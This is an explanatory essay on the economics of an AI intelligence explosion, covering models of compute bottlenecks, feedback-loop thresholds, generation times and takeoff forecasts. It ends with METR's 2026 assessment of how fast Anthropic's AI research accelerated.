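If the two weights are equal, labour and compute both start at 1, and σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1/E + 1/L), which starts at 1. As L grows without limit while E stays at 1, 1/L approaches zero and F approaches 2. Unlimited AI labour therefore only doubles the research rate, or less if parallel work causes losses. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of E times L, which has no cap.

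| AI labour | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

Research speed has a cap whenever σ is below 1, but the cap rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With equal weights, it is 16 times the current speed when σ is 0.8 and 512 times when σ is 0.9. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent endless acceleration and still allow research to run hundreds of times faster than it does now.

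In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ equals 1, it is r(1−γ) > 1, where 1−γ is labour's weight. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

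When σ is 1, labour's weight equals its share of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts this share at about 0.7, based on research and development spending in general. AI companies spend far more of their money on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries are only about a third of the cost of developing a model. The highest central estimate of r that Chan and colleagues cite, 1.9, falls to 1.3 with the general figure and to 0.6 with the one for AI, which is below the threshold.

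### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. A company that can easily replace people with chips will respond by buying much more compute per employee, so they could infer σ from the strength of the response. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

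Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier-size experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. Researchers may need experiments of that size because frontier models keep growing, and a test on a tiny model may be a poor guide to what works on a huge one. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

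The two versions reach different results because prices move in opposite directions in them. In both, wages became a smaller share of companies' budgets. In the raw-compute version, the price of a unit of compute was falling, so companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input. In the other version, the price of a frontier-sized experiment was rising faster than wages, so companies seem to have paid more and more for something they could not replace.

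Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier version, this assumes that the number of possible experiments never changed, so the data can hardly show what happens when it does. The raw-compute estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the question is whether the number is above or below 1, and this change moved it below.

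The main disagreement is over whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. Eth and Davidson give reasons to think they need not. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of any given size. If experiments must match frontier models, however, better software doesn't help, because the improvement that makes research compute go further also makes the frontier models larger. A one-time advance that let researchers run experiments at a thousandth of the size would raise the cap on the number of experiments a thousandfold, but it wouldn't remove the cap. That would require AI researchers to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues reasonably call the evidence on compute mixed and ask for more data.

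AI developers need chips for training runs as well as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the amount of training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but further efficiency gains add nothing without more compute.

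### A condition for the present loop

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive one that also covers the stage before that. They ask when progress would go on accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute, and their answer is a product of three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

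Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is λ/β, which is r. In the simple derivation, doubling efficiency doubled the entire research workforce, so the other two factors multiplied to 1 and dropped out. While people still do part of the work, doubling efficiency less than doubles the workforce. It could have a larger effect if a smarter system is worth more than extra copies of the old one.

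The calibration sets r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On this scale, the response of capability to efficiency is estimated at about 6.5, so the remaining factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, adopting it would have had to raise the company's research productivity by about 15%.

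The estimate of the actual gain starts from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Since then, the index has risen by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. To reach it, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

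Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself. But that conclusion also depends on r being 1. If algorithms have really been improving tenfold a year, r is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a 9% gain would exceed it. However, OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower r. The loop probably does not sustain itself yet, though the margin is uncertain. The 9% is an average over more than a year in which the gain per point was probably rising, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

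Crossing the threshold at which AI research sustains the loop might bring only a short burst of progress if AI can speed up just part of the work, the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

### Efficiency and capability

In all these formulas, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore breaks research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute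 used to run it.

Greater AI efficiency cannot sustain the loop by itself, because the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit progress. Tadepalli's baseline elasticity between tasks is 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labour raises output about sixfold if it can do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do nine-tenths of them. Thorstad's figure for nine-tenths was tenfold, which corresponds to an elasticity of zero. Greater capability alone is also insufficient, because it spreads a fixed amount of compute over more tasks without adding any AI researchers.

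An explosion therefore needs both the efficiency return and the capability return to be above 1, so the lower of the two is the limiting one. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, which is r measured on the cost of running AI. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for each doubling of research. Tadepalli estimates this return from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. In the baseline, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

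| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect how far published estimates differ. It is a firmer finding that efficiency was the lower return in 80% of the combinations. The speed of efficiency progress also matters more than all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

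The baseline efficiency return is 1.07, and a small change would push it below 1. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff, which has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. With the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues use for staff and compute together, the return falls to 0.84. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu investigated could stop many of the explosions in that 49%.

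### Labs that cross the threshold together

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by asking, much as Yudkowsky did with k, whether one small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The condition is:

R_AI = χa/σ > 1

The gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost. A fraction χ of that gain survives testing, review, training and deployment. Burtsev uses σ for the rate at which further progress gets harder, not for the elasticity of substitution. If AI does all the research and nothing is lost, a becomes λ and σ becomes β, so R_AI again equals r.

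This condition concerns whether gains grow from one cycle to the next, so it does not depend directly on how fast AI is improving. A company that doubles its spending may progress much faster without getting closer to the threshold, and a loop that has just crossed it may look ordinary. R_AI can also fall back below 1 when the good ideas within one approach to AI run out, then rise again after a breakthrough.

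Burtsev does not estimate a, χ or σ, so the simulations illustrate the model but do not test whether the real loop has reached the threshold. Only the baseline timescale draws on outside evidence. Burtsev used expert surveys to place human-level AI 24 years away without feedback. With a gain of 3, R_AI rises slightly above 1 and drops below it again before AI reaches the human level, but the wait still shrinks to about 13 years. With a gain of 0.5, R_AI never reaches 1, yet human-level AI still arrives nearly three years earlier than the baseline.

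The result with the most practical importance is that AI research can accelerate across several companies even if none could sustain the loop alone. Suppose that an improvement at either of two labs leads to 0.7 of a further improvement at the same lab and, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, to 0.5 at the other. Each lab alone is below the threshold of 1. But if both make one unit of progress, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.5 from its rival's in the next cycle. The total is 1.2, so progress at both labs accelerates. A company that measured only how much its own AI helped its own research would find 0.7 and wrongly conclude that the loop was dying out.

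## What sets the timescale

A company that knew its r exactly would still not know how much AI would improve in the next year, because r determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down as the loop repeats. Progress also depends on the initial growth rate, and if that rate is low, progress can stay slow for years even with a favourable r.

### A slow explosion and a fast fizzle

With compute fixed and AI doing all the research, Jones's equation shortens to:

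dA/dt = kA^p

Here p is the exponent 1+λ−β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Suppose two loops both start at A = 1. The first has p = 1.2, so its growth rate rises over time. That rate starts at 0.693 a year, which would double efficiency once a year if it stayed constant. The second has p = 0.8, so its growth rate falls, but it starts at 8.32 a year, which would double efficiency every month if it stayed constant.

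If g₀ is the initial growth rate, the solution of the equation is:

A(t) = [1 − (p−1)g₀t]^(−1/(p−1))

When p is above 1, the expression in brackets shrinks as time passes. A becomes infinite when the brackets reach zero, at:

t* = 1/((p−1)g₀)

For the accelerating loop this is 1/(0.2 × 0.693), or about 7.2 years. For the slowing loop, p−1 is negative, so the expression in brackets keeps growing and A stays finite forever.

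| Time since the start | Accelerating loop (p = 1.2) | Slowing loop (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1 | 134 |
| 2 years | 5.1 | 1,500 |
| 4 years | 57 | 26,000 |
| 6 years | 7,400 | 160,000 |
| 7 years | 44 million | 320,000 |

In the first year, the accelerating loop, which eventually "explodes", grows 2.1-fold, while the slowing loop, which never does, grows about 134-fold. The accelerating loop overtakes the slowing one only after 6.6 years, when both have grown about 250,000-fold. For plans covering the next two years, the slowing loop is therefore the greater concern.

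In the formula for t*, doubling g₀ halves the wait for an explosion. Lowering p from 1.2 to 1.02 increases t* from 7 years to 72, even though the loop is still above the threshold for an explosion. Many estimates of r are close to 1, so even a loop above the threshold could take a long time to explode.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's older, less formal approach treats speed as the ratio of effort to difficulty, which he calls optimization power and recalcitrance. This is the ratio Thorstad criticised. Bostrom had several reasons to think recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A last missing insight might make everything else work at once, a machine that had just learned to read well might absorb the whole internet, or its owners might buy it far more hardware.

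In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked why a human-level machine that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to that level. This objection has held up, because developers trained language models on much of the internet years before the models could do useful research. Developers also already buy chips on an enormous scale. These are one-time gains, and companies have mostly taken them in advance.

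The notes also cover a case where effort suddenly increased. Public funding for renewable energy research in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the usual measures of progress in those technologies show surprisingly little response, and some are almost straight lines. This is one hand-picked case, and public money is only part of the effort, but it is a reason not to assume that more optimization power promptly speeds up progress.

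No one can calculate a date from a ratio without numbers. The notes' step-by-step version of Bostrom's argument concludes that a human-level AI would become superintelligent "within minutes to years", which is a wide range, since a year is about half a million minutes. One of his sample curves becomes infinite after 18 months. But *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of Bostrom's book by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, cites Bostrom's statement that his equations were "intended for illustration only".

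### Improvement comes in steps

In equations like dA/dt = kA^p, improvement is continuous, with each tiny gain in efficiency feeding straight back into research. Ord objects that real feedback loops take time to complete each cycle. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the howl rises in steps, though it seems to swell smoothly, because the sound has to cross the room before it reaches the microphone again. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. In AI, a step can last months or years.

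Suppose that each generation adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If a generation takes six months, this takes two and a half years. A grows very quickly but stays finite after any number of generations. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A would become infinite after the time of a single generation, because the gains compound continuously instead of once per generation.

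To allow for generations of different lengths, Ord lets the nth generation take a time Tₙ and add an amount ΔAₙ. He then proves that A becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The first condition allows infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the second ensures that they don't converge on a finite level. Suppose the first generation takes a year. If each one takes half as long as the last, all of them together take two years. If instead the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so a finite period can hold only finitely many generations. Ten years would hold about 12,000.

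However large the gains are, they cannot make up for generations that shorten too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. If generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, A never becomes infinite. If it instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, A does become infinite.

The first case is more worrying than the second because A becomes large much sooner. Starting from A = 1, it would have 620 digits after little more than two years. In the second case, the generation times add up to about 100 years, and one year before the end of that period A would have reached only about 460. Ord's theorem gives the condition for infinite growth, which, as with the two continuous loops, is different from fast growth.

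### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If growth follows the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. If dA/dt = A log(A), for example, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another.

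In continuous models, this middle class of growth, which is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time, occurs only under a narrow range of conditions. It becomes the normal case once generations take time, because it then covers every loop in which the gains grow faster than A itself and the generation time cannot shrink to zero.

Suppose that a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in a year and 3 trillion-fold in two, but never become infinite. Someone who knew only the standard equation might wrongly infer from the rising growth rate that it would. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out growth to infinity in a finite time without strong assumptions about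 the rest of the curve. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which would be more informative than growth rates alone.

Hardly anyone who works on these models thinks a real quantity will become infinite. They expect the equations to fail before t*, but the equations can still describe the earlier stages well.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The best-known way for growth to reach infinity in a finite time is for each generation to take less time than the last. Ord credits this idea to Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting on AI. In this scenario, AIs do the research that speeds up computers, and each doubling of computing speed makes them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … years, which adds up to four years, as in Yudkowsky's schedule.

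Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had a somewhat different model, in which money buys more artificial researchers instead of faster ones:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, measured so that the human community of the day equals 1, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and A is a constant set so that computing costs halve every four years when c stays at 1. As c grows, costs fall faster, so each dollar buys more researchers, who make costs fall faster still.

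| Spending rate R | Years until c becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 21.5 |

All three versions explode, after anywhere from about 5 years to more than 20, depending only on the level of spending. Solomonoff favoured the middle row, which corresponded to spending ten million dollars a year. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and claimed only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

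In practice, doubling times could not keep halving as they do in the 2 + 1 + 0.5 series. By the tenth doubling, the researchers would have about 34 hours to design, manufacture and install chips twice as fast as the previous ones. By the twentieth, they would have two minutes. If no doubling could take less than three months, the pace would level off at four doublings a year.

| | No minimum | Minimum of three months |
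|---|---|---|
| First thousandfold rise (10 doublings) | 4.0 years | 5.25 years |
| Second thousandfold rise (10 more) | about 34 hours | 2.5 years |

The minimum generation time barely affects how long the first thousandfold rise takes, but it lengthens the second from a day and a half to two and a half years. Ord expects real loops to behave roughly this way. Growth would speed up from its human-driven rate while AI shortened the generations, become fast but steadily exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off as the technology approached its limits.

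### What a generation has to wait for

Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds to decades. It can take an AI seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

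The fastest improvement loops probably run out soonest. A better scaffold, for example, can improve the performance of a fixed model only so far. The generation time that matters for a long rise in capability is therefore that of the slowest step it requires.

For software, that step is usually training. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that a training run for a leading model takes about three months. Improvements made after the main run can take much less time, and developers could test some of them within a day. Experiments add further delay, since one that trains a model of nearly the largest size takes nearly as long as the main run.

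If each generation takes three months, only four fit in a year. In Chalmers's argument, a hundredfold rise takes 49 steps of 10%. At three months each, those steps would take more than 12 years, and at a week each they would take less than one. If the length of a generation is fixed, a fast takeoff requires large gains per generation, such as a tenfold improvement with each new model.

New chips take longer. A factory can begin to print a new design within weeks, but the new chips make little difference until there are many of them relative to the old ones. Davidson and colleagues observe that NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year. If the number of chips grew at a similar pace, printing as many as already existed would take about 12 months. Building a new chip factory takes years.

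People also slow AI development for as long as they take part in it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides a task into small decisions and assumes that a person has to specify the ones that are new to the AI and then check the output. In simulations where 30% of the decisions were new, a much more capable AI that corrected most of its own mistakes cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. But doubling the length of a task still doubled the human effort.

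Liang admits that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. In Liang's model, it disappears once an AI can do a whole task, including the checking, and human effort then no longer depends on the task's length. A company could therefore go, perhaps abruptly, from generations that take months of staff time to generations that take almost none. Whether a company hands over the checking is partly a choice, so the generation time depends on policy as well as technology.

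### A forecast in years of progress

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, is the fullest attempt to quantify these considerations. The forecast begins when a company first uses AI that can do all its AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each working 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, which multiplies research labour by 900. They also assume that compute stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or get legal advice.

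The model is a loop with a few lines of code. Software had recently been doubling about every three months, measured by how many copies of an AI researcher the improvement is worth. The first doubling after automation is shorter, by a factor that depends on how much the new labour speeds up research. After that, each doubling takes

2^(q(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where q is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. This r already includes a discount for the fixed supply of chips for experiments. It falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software can improve no further.

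| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| q | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the median values, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the second takes about 3% less time. The acceleration ends when software has covered a sixth of the distance to its ceiling, because r has by then fallen from 1.2 to 1. From then on each doubling takes longer than the last, though progress remains far faster than it was before automation.

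Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of inputs from these ranges and ran the model on each. They report a chance of about 60% that software alone would compress more than 3 years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than 10 years into that time. A year of progress here means the gains that better software and more compute together had recently produced in a year. Three such years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

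These results depend more on the initial speed-up than the discussion of feedback suggests. Software accounted for about half of recent progress, so for software alone to deliver 3 years of total progress in one year, it has to improve at 6 times its old speed. Forethought's range of initial speed-ups gives a 60% chance of a speed-up that large or larger. This calculation ignores feedback. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other results.

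| Progress | Time allowed | Forethought's simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a whole year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down nearly cancel out, and both headline figures are almost the same without feedback. But over four months, feedback doubles the chance of achieving 3 years of progress, and 10 years of progress would be impossible without it within these ranges.

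The size of the initial speed-up therefore matters, but the evidence for it is thin. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden drew on, five researchers estimated that such a workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, and their average answer implied a speed-up of 10 for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total implied 28. Other methods gave 15 and 21. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

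How much more efficient AI training can become is even less certain. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, compared with perhaps 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would therefore make AI training about 10,000 times as efficient. They then estimate how much better a learning system could be than a human brain, which sees little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant things and can't copy what another brain has learned. They allow a factor of 3 to 30 for "fundamental improvements" to the brain's learning algorithm.

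One reader asked why that range was not 300, or 3 million, and objected that so much formal modelling makes guesses look like evidence. Davidson conceded that this estimate was especially poorly grounded and that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was wider than the range in the simulation. He got many of the figures by asking people with relevant expertise to guess and then having others review the results. But he defended the calculation because it shows what the guesses imply and lets anyone who disagrees put in different ones.

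The simulation adds no knowledge about its inputs, but it shows which of them affect the results. When another reader noticed that the upper estimates added up to more than the draft had claimed, Davidson reran the model with a much higher ceiling. The chance of more than 3 years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of more than 10 years rose by about ten percentage points.

Two variants test the structure of the model. The first accounts for training each new generation from scratch, so as progress speeds up, AI has to use some of its software gains to shorten training runs instead of increasing ability. This barely changes the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years, with a higher r and more room to improve because the process starts earlier. This raises the chance of more than 10 years of progress in one year to 32%. Forethought counts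 this as consistent with "somewhat unlikely", but it is nearly double the original figure.

The conclusion that holds up best is a rough estimate. If AI could take over all AI research, it would be reasonable to expect several years of progress in one year. Ten years of progress in that time would be possible, but thirty would require something outside the model, such as a wholly new approach to AI. The forecast is also conservative because it assumes constant compute, and companies are unlikely to stop buying chips.

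### Software, chip technology and factories

Davidson and colleagues distinguish two other loops besides the software one. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the better chips run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips, which run more AI and more robots.

| Loop | Longest wait | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
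|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model: about 3 months | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Printing enough new chips: many months | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | 80% | 10^5 times |

The room to grow is measured in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips. All the figures are rough, and the probabilities don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles.

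The slower a feedback loop is, the more likely it is to accelerate. Software is the fastest loop but the least likely to accelerate, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI can add researchers. Chip research is more likely to accelerate, since each doubling of research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. Factories are the most likely to accelerate, because if robots can build everything that goes into a robot, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they build more, and any improvement in their design speeds growth further.

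The limits on each feedback loop also affect speed, because a loop that is further from its limit can accelerate for longer. Present methods could deliver about a hundredfold of the possible millionfold improvement in chip technology, and the rest would require approaching the physical minimum for the energy that ordinary computation uses. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on the energy available on Earth, and capturing all the sun's output would allow a further billionfold increase.

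AI will probably automate software research first and factories last, so an explosion may not have a single timescale. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which a rapid software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, and further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories. Generations would then get longer, whereas in Solomonoff's series they get shorter. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build factories so much faster that the later feedback loops take over without a noticeable pause. In a third, gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology accelerates progress, and the explosion begins at the pace of the early 2020s, when effective compute grew about tenfold a year.

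They also estimate that progress could conceivably reach about 100 times that pace, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. For chip production, they point to fruit flies, which mature in about a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double its supply of small brains in days. This shows that a kind of computer can reproduce that quickly, but not that a factory could make general-purpose chips at the same rate. The 100-fold figure is better treated as an outer limit than as a forecast.

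### Human time and machine time

All of these durations are in calendar time. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, like the ones at the start of Forethought's forecast, does a month of thinking in a day. A three-month training run gives it seven and a half years to think about what to do next. Forethought suggests that after six years' worth of progress the systems might run at 120 times human speed, and the same training run would then give them 30 years.

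Bostrom argued that it is physically possible for an AI to think at least a million times as fast as a human, since light travels more than a million times as fast as a nerve signal and transistors switch more than a million times as fast as neurons fire. MIRI calculated that at that speed, an AI could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 250,000 years' worth in three months. MIRI was responding to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had objected in a review of *Superintelligence* that running faster only saves time. It replied that saving time is the advantage that worries Bostrom, but conceded that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the time needed to build it could matter more than the speed of thought.

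Comparing transistors with neurons is a poor guide to how fast AI systems think. A chip may switch billions of times a second, but a large model needs a vast number of operations for each word it produces. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second, roughly the same as NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022. *llms can be faster* argues that no law of nature requires a human-level AI to think at human speed, and cites specialized chips that already produce text far faster than the usual ones. These claims are compatible because thinking speed depends on how many calculations a thought requires and how much hardware the owner gives the AI. An owner with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between more copies and faster ones.

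Faster thought does not shorten the steps that involve waiting for something physical, so as AI systems get faster, training runs, printing and construction take up a larger share of the time needed to produce each generation. The people around these systems notice the speed immediately. In the 16 hours between a manager leaving work at five and returning at nine the next morning, an AI running at 120 times human speed has the equivalent of 80 days to think.

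## What measurements show about the present speed

So far, researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research only while people still do part of the work. Forethought's forecast starts later, on the day a company automates all its AI research. The most detailed measurement comes from Anthropic, whose models seem to have improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

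METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models. Anthropic declined a few requests and could remove any non-public information before publication, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

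The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based partly on this result and partly on evidence that remains secret, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

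Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in the trend, could explain the data if only public models are counted. Adding the newer, unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

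Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but this growth had not sped up, so METR confidently ruled it out as the cause of the faster progress. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

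The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree on the figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) mentions a researcher who told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a big breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. That is a good argument against any single event as the explanation, but a company that kept hiring faster than it used to could keep up a faster pace for as long as it did so.

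METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithmic ideas, or compute for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

### How firm the doubling is

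The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. This kind of index has no natural unit, so the distance between two models depends on how METR assumes difficulty is spread across the tasks. Other assumptions gave values from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

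METR gives further reasons why its estimate may be too high. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The index also consists of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Such tasks are the easiest to train on, and progress on messier work, such as deciding what a research team should do next, may have sped up less. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

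Outsiders cannot assess most of this themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

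How far METR's measurements can be relied on depends partly on its independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access to their models and free use of them, according to an Associated Press report carried by NDTV. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that a group can check a company whose cooperation it needs.

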